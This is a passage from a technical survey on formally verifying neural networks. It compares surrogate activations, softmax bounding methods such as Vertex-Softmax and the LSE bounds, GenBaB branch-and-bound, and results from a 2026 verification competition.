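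Other results depend on the task and on the version of ReLU attention. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a one-layer ReLU model did about as well as softmax on a small artificial task, without forming an "attention sink", where nearly all the weight goes to the first token when there is nothing to look up. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) tested a modified ReLU attention that takes less computation on long inputs. It had a higher loss than softmax when predicting masked words.

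ReLU attention leaves the products in place, just as sparsemax does, so exact verification is still a quadratic problem.

### Hard attention

Hard attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, so the weights in the example become (1, 0, 0). *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) distinguishes between unique hard attention, which picks the leftmost of any tied tokens, and average hard attention, which divides the weight equally among them.

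A row of K scores has only K cases under unique hard attention. In each case the output is the value of the chosen token, so the products of weights and values disappear. The products of queries and keys remain because the solver still has to compare scores to select the case. The output can jump when two scores cross, so a counterexample exactly at a tie needs checking on the real network, as with the unit step.

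Hard attention is difficult to train because a small change in a score normally leaves every weight unchanged, so the queries and keys receive no gradient. Researchers use it mainly in proofs about what transformers can compute, and there is little evidence on how accurate trained models with hard attention would be. The rise in perplexity from Somani's two program heads gives some idea, although those heads follow rules even more restricted than hard attention.

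Hard attention could instead serve as a surrogate for a softmax head that already concentrates on one token. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a bound on the error. If the highest of n scores exceeds all the others by more than γ, the absolute differences between the hard and softmax weights add up to at most

2n·exp(−γ).

With ten tokens and a gap of 10, this bound is 0.0009. If no value exceeds 5 in magnitude, the head's output changes by at most 0.0045, which can be included in the output error bound like any other activation error. The verifier must first prove that, throughout the input region, the same token has the highest score and the gap is at least γ. For the example scores, the gap is 0.4 and the bound is 4.0, which is useless because the absolute differences between two sets of weights never add up to more than 2.

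Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 widens the gaps between them. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) shows that softmax attention can simulate hard attention in this way, with a factor that depends on the smallest gap. But scaling the scores produces a different network, which would need testing again.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, with a score gap of 256, a common way of computing softmax in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives exactly the hard-attention weights, because the exponentials of the lower scores round to zero. The proof does not extend to softmax over the real numbers, or automatically to faster implementations that compute in a different order.

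### Keeping softmax and bounding it

If the deployed transformer has to keep softmax, a verifier can enclose the weights between simpler functions, which makes it incomplete.

Earlier methods bound softmax in two linear steps. The first softmax weight is p₁ = 1/q, where q = 1 + Σ_{j>1} exp(z_j − z₁). These methods bound each exponential above and below with straight lines, do the same for 1/q, and combine the results, so the final bounds include error from both steps.

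Wei and colleagues reduce this error by using curved bounds. A convex solver accepts any convex lower bound and any concave upper bound, so there is no need to replace a curve with a line when it already bends the right way. Their first pair of bounds, ER, keeps the exponentials and the reciprocal wherever they have the right shape and uses chords only elsewhere. Their second pair, LSE, starts from the logarithm of the weight,

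ln p₁ = −ln(1 + Σ_{j>1} exp(z_j − z₁)).

The right-hand side is concave, so it can serve as its own upper bound. Exponentiating an upper or lower bound on ln p₁, again with a chord where necessary, gives a bound on p₁.

If the scores of two tokens differ by anything from −2 to 2, the first token's softmax weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The weight is 0.50 when the scores are equal.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
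|---|---|---|
| Two linear steps | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| ER | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| LSE | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The linear upper bound is even looser than the constant 0.88. Wei and colleagues prove that the ER bounds are never looser than the linear bounds, and that the LSE upper bound is never looser than the ER upper bound. They also prove that the LSE lower bound is at least as tight as the ER lower bound for two tokens. With more tokens, either can be tighter.

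Most fast verifiers for transformers need linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues use planes that touch their curved bounds at the middle of the score range. The planes are looser than the curves, but the verifier linearises only once instead of at every step. They tested this approach on three digit classifiers with attention, allowing each pixel to change by up to 5 of its 256 levels. The verifier proved robustness for 81%, 72% and 41% of test images with the best of the new bounds, compared with 68%, 30% and 13% with the linear ones. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most about two percentage points.

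### The exact optimum over a box of scores

Bounding each attention weight separately ignores how the network uses the weights. When a verifier reaches softmax, it often already has an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient c_j for each weight's effect on the final output. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact minimum of Σ c_j·softmax(s)_j when each score can vary independently within its interval.

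Let y_j = exp(s_j). The quantity to minimise is then

R = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K·y_K)/(y₁ + … + y_K).

With all other scores fixed, R = (c_i·y_i + A)/(y_i + D), where A and D are constants. Its derivative with respect to y_i is (c_i·D − A)/(y_i + D)², whose sign doesn't depend on y_i. R is therefore monotonic in y_i, so moving s_i to one end of its interval never increases R. Repeating this for every score shows that the minimum occurs at a corner of the box.

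A box has 2ᴷ corners, but only K + 1 of them need checking. R is a weighted average of the coefficients, so at its minimum r, tokens with coefficients below r should have as much weight as possible and those with coefficients above r as little as possible. If the coefficients are sorted from smallest to largest, the minimizing corner therefore puts the first m scores at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, for some m from 0 to K. The total time is proportional to K·log K, most of it spent sorting.

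In the running example, let the coefficients be the values −1, 1 and 2, and let each score vary by up to 0.2.

| Scores at their upper ends | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.062 |
| First | −0.157 |
| First and second | −0.017 |
| All three | 0.062 |

The minimum is −0.157. Bounding the three weights separately and combining the results would give −0.192.

#### Sound but not complete

The minimum is exact for the box of scores but not necessarily for the network. Suppose all three scores in the example depend on a single pixel, which raises or lowers them by the same amount. Adding the same number to every score leaves softmax unchanged, so the true output is always 0.062. The verifier still cannot prove that the output is at least 0, because the box contains combinations of scores that no input produces. A verifier that uses only the bounds on the scores is therefore sound but not complete.

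Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a better bound from the coefficients and score intervals alone. Improving the bound requires information that the intervals don't contain, such as how the scores vary together or how they relate to the values. Splitting the input region can also help because it narrows the intervals.

They added their method to CROWN, a verifier that carries linear bounds from layer to layer. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that each version proved robust, on small digit classifiers with one attention layer.

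| Digits | Tokens | Permitted change | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The improvement was large for two classes, but with all ten digits the verifier still could not certify most images. Adding a feedforward block after attention made verification harder. On Fashion-MNIST, with a permitted change of 0.02, the verifier certified 14.0% of all test images, up from 5.6%, while the network classified 70.8% correctly. Much of the remaining looseness in these cases comes from the bounds on scores, values and later layers, which an exact treatment of softmax cannot fix.

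The new method also did better than the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues on artificial problems. With four tokens, it certified 18.0% of cases, compared with 12.8% for the LSE bounds. With 32 or more tokens, neither method certified any.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared their method, Vertex-Softmax, with a branch-and-bound verifier that had up to ten minutes per problem. On one small attention block, Vertex-Softmax certified 62.5% of cases and took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch-and-bound certified 50.0% and took several minutes per case. With more time, branch-and-bound could in principle certify more cases than Vertex-Softmax, because it keeps splitting the input region.

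### Using ReLU to bound the products

Tighter bounds on the products of queries and keys narrow the score intervals. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens these bounds by adding a ReLU to the verifier's calculation, not to the network.

Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes lie above the product qk throughout this square:

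A = q − k + 1 and B = k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, A is 3 and B is −1, so B is exact and A is far too high. At q = −1 and k = 1, it is the other way round. The earlier method that Liu and colleagues use as their baseline always chooses A. The smaller of the two planes is much tighter, with a largest error of 1 instead of 4, and a ReLU expresses it exactly:

min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

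A MILP solver could include both planes as constraints, but verifiers that propagate bounds from layer to layer need a single plane. The standard lower bound on ReLU(x) in such verifiers is αx, for some α between 0 and 1. Using it here gives the plane (1 − α)A + αB, a valid upper bound for every α in that range. The baseline corresponds to α = 0. With α = 1/2, the plane is the constant 1, and the largest error falls from 4 to 2. The same method gives lower bounds on the product.

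Liu and colleagues choose α in two ways. The rule-based method sets α to 0 or 1 for each product, depending on the range of A − B. The optimised method adjusts all the α values together by gradient descent to raise the verified margin, and stops as soon as the margin is positive.

The evaluation covered 1,400 verification tasks on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each task was to find the largest change to one word's embedding (the vector that represents it) for which the verifier could prove that the classification stays the same. With one layer, the new versions roughly matched or slightly beat the baseline. With six layers, the rule-based version certified changes up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, the certified changes reached about 2.7 times the size of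 the baseline's.

The optimised version did worse than the baseline on only one task, but it was much slower. For the six-layer model trained on film reviews, it took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 for the baseline and 13 for the rule-based version. The rule-based version is therefore fast enough to try first, although it did worse than the baseline on some tasks with the deeper models.

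The certified changes apply to embeddings, not directly to words. A region around one word's embedding may contain few or no embeddings of other words, so certifying a larger region doesn't necessarily protect the classifier against more synonyms.

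## Surrogates compared with verifying the smooth network directly

Some verifiers now accept sigmoid, GELU and softmax without a surrogate. For a network built from standard smooth functions, trying one of these verifiers first makes sense because it needs no conversion and its proofs apply to the smooth network itself. A surrogate is worth building if the network has learned activation functions or if someone else must be able to check the proof. No published study appears to compare the two approaches on the same smooth network, so this advice rests on arguments and indirect evidence.

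### How direct verifiers work

A direct verifier computes an input interval for each neuron and encloses the activation's curve over that interval between two straight lines. It carries these lines through the layers to get bounds on the output. If the bounds don't prove the property, it splits one neuron's interval in two, draws tighter lines on each part and recalculates the bounds. It discards every part that satisfies the property and continues with the others until none are left or time runs out. For a sigmoid with an input between −2 and 2, for example, the closest parallel lines that enclose the curve are 0.055 apart. Splitting at 0 reduces the gap to 0.041, and splitting again at −1 and 1 reduces it to at most 0.012.

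The lines closest to a single neuron's activation curve do not always give the tightest output range for the network. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two sigmoids in which the output has to stay positive. The closest lines give an output range of −0.079 to 6.073, which leaves the property undecided. Looser lines, tangent to the curve at the ends of the interval, give a range of 0.177 to 5.817, which proves that the output stays positive.

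### Tests of branch-and-bound on smooth networks

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to split smooth functions. Its method, GenBaB, estimates how much each possible split would improve the output bound and chooses the neuron with the largest estimated improvement. It looks up where to split in a precomputed table of points that make the bounding lines on both sides as tight as possible.

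They tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. They left out images that a basic bound calculation proved robust and images on which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. Each image had a time limit of 300 seconds. In the table, 4 × 100 means four layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | Images | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
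|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 100 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

Splitting helped much less on wider and deeper networks, and less on larger input regions. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, GenBaB verified 35 images for a 4 × 100 GELU network, compared with 34 without splitting. On eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, splitting verified between 0 and 9 more images per 100.

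The vision transformers are weak evidence that GenBaB can split softmax and products effectively, because these networks also contain ReLUs. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 47 and 55 images on the two transformers in the table, almost as many as splitting everything. For the smooth operations, good bounds mattered more than splitting. On the three attention networks of Wei and colleagues from the previous section, GenBaB verified 90%, 91% and 46% of images, up from 81%, 72% and 41%.

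Another test used networks that propose operating plans for an electricity grid. The verifier had to show that a plan doesn't violate physical constraints by too much, and the constraints contain sines, sigmoids and products. Of 23 properties, an attack refuted one and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16.

### Smooth networks in the 2026 verification competition

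Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs different tools on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Five of the benchmarks in the main track clearly contain smooth functions. The table shows how many properties four of the leading tools proved or refuted.

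| Benchmark | Smooth operations | Properties | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits under realistic distortions | Sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Electricity grid | Sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| Database and video-streaming systems | Sigmoid | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| Object detection | Sigmoid | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
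| Vision transformers | Softmax, products | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, decided between 62% and 100% of the properties on each of these benchmarks. On the ReLU benchmarks in the same track, its share was between 63% and 100%. Smooth functions are therefore no longer a barrier in themselves, at least at the sizes and time limits of the competition. But the benchmarks use different networks, and some designers deliberately chose hard properties, so the similar shares don't show that smooth networks are as easy to verify as ReLU ones.

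The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most properties that an attack could refute, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. On the distorted digits, eight properties were false, and for seven of them ACT gave either a wrong answer or no valid counterexample.

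### The missing comparison

None of the 13 teams describes replacing smooth activations with piecewise-linear ones, so the competition doesn't compare surrogates with direct verification. Shi and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a ReLU network and verified 46.2% of 1,000 images. However, their study has no smooth counterpart to that network, and they didn't filter its images in the same way.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) comes closer, applying one method to ReLU and sigmoid networks on each of three image datasets. But it measures computation time and the size of explanations (sets of input features that provably determine a prediction), not the share of properties decided. Schwartz and colleagues did not compare their surrogates with a verifier like GenBaB.

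A useful experiment would verify one trained GELU network in three ways: directly, through a surrogate with a proved error bound, and after conversion to ReLU. Each run would use the same properties, hardware and time limit. Until someone does this, any claim that one method is faster is a guess.

### Which network the answer covers

A direct verifier uses linear bounds that enclose the real activation function, so its proofs apply to the smooth network without a separate argument to carry them over from a surrogate. Verifying a surrogate leaves some properties of the smooth network undecided because of the approximation error, but this doesn't matter if the developer deploys the surrogate itself.

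Rounding can undermine both kinds of proof and complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the property's constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the constraints exactly. If the output met them only within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its counterexample could not invalidate another tool's proof.

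### Whether the verifier always finishes

Neither using a surrogate nor verifying the smooth network directly is guaranteed to decide whether a property holds for the smooth network. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm for smooth activations that always terminates with the right answer. When a property has zero margin, both GenBaB's splitting and the refinement of a surrogate can fail to reach a decision.

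An exact verifier is guaranteed to finish only on a fixed piecewise-linear network. This guarantee is useful in practice when that network is small and is the one deployed. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou on two networks that help detect faults in the reaction wheels that turn a satellite. Each network has 10 hidden ReLUs, and Marabou always reaches a conclusive answer on networks this small. Longuet and colleagues note that nonlinear activations can make Marabou's answer inconclusive.

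### The cost of more accuracy

Both routes can split a neuron's input interval. A MILP solver does so when it chooses among a surrogate's segments, but only at breakpoints fixed in advance. Once it has chosen a segment for every neuron, only the activation error remains, and more branching can't reduce it. A direct verifier can keep splitting wherever its bounds are too loose.

If a network has 100 smooth neurons and three of them cause most of the looseness in the bounds, a direct verifier can split each of those three once, creating at most eight subproblems, without splitting the other 97. Making a surrogate four times as accurate requires doubling the number of segments at all 100 neurons. The solver won't explore every combination of segments, but it has to handle the extra variables and constraints. Allocating the segments unevenly helps only if the developer can predict which neurons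 will matter.

The direct verifier loses this advantage if accuracy matters at nearly every neuron, because splitting all 100 neurons once could create 2¹⁰⁰ subproblems. A surrogate's tight MILP encoding can then be useful, since each linear program covers all the neurons together. This gives tighter bounds than propagating linear bounds from layer to layer with the same relaxations, but each calculation takes longer.

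Surrogates also benefit from progress in verifying piecewise-linear networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties within 116 seconds each, whereas Reluplex had needed days for some of them. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) improved Marabou's bounds by considering selected groups of neurons together, which raised the number of queries Marabou decided from 156 to 245 out of 272 on networks with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Such improvements apply immediately to a surrogate written as a ReLU network, although its many segments make it larger than an ordinary ReLU network with the same layers.

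### Using one approximation for many queries

Reusing one surrogate suits robustness tests on many images, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, though it loses some accuracy in the small region around each image. Direct verifiers also reuse some work, but less of it. GenBaB computes its table of splitting points once per model, which took 49 seconds for the sigmoid, 82 for GELU and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer. The verifier still has to calculate new bounds for every query, but it can fit them to the region being checked.

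A developer can combine the two approaches by using a direct verifier to prove that a surrogate is accurate, then checking later properties on the surrogate. One competition benchmark already includes a similar problem. It divides the inputs of an aircraft-taxiing controller into regions and assigns each region a linear model. The task is to determine whether the controller's output stays within a fixed distance of the model. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and refuting one. Two of them support only ReLU networks, so the controller must be piecewise linear too. The same check on a smooth controller would provide the error bound that ordinary distillation lacks.

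### Checking the proof independently

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, whichever method produced it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and verifiers make mistakes. Shi and colleagues note that an earlier study using Marabou reported proving 96 of 100 images robust on a sigmoid network, although an attack showed that at most 92 could be. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once.

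The competition doesn't require tools to produce proofs that other software can check, and Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal. Surrogates have an advantage because Marabou can already produce them for ReLU networks. A checker would also have to confirm that the surrogate matches the smooth network closely enough. The error at each neuron involves a function of one variable, so the formulas from earlier sections make this step fairly simple.

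### Learned activation functions

Surrogates are most clearly useful for networks with learned activation functions, such as KANs. GenBaB chooses its splitting points for a library of known functions, while the dynamic program of Schwartz and colleagues only needs to evaluate a function and bound its slope. They say that about five pieces approximate sigmoid and tanh well, but that fixed approximations like these fail for learned functions built from splines or bell-shaped curves.

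A direct verifier might still handle a learned function by breaking it into operations it supports. But bounding the parts separately can be very loose. Take the function

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 0.1)²)

for x between −2 and 2. The two bell curves nearly cancel, so g never exceeds 0.09. A single line above the first curve must be at least 1 at x = 0, and a single line below the second can be no higher than about 0.02 there. The verifier's first upper bound on g is therefore at least 0.98, more than ten times the true maximum. A surrogate approximates g as a whole and avoids this problem.

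Schwartz and colleagues suggest that their method could also improve GenBaB by choosing its splitting points. A direct verifier could then use the breakpoints computed for a surrogate and still split further where necessary, but nobody appears to have tested this.
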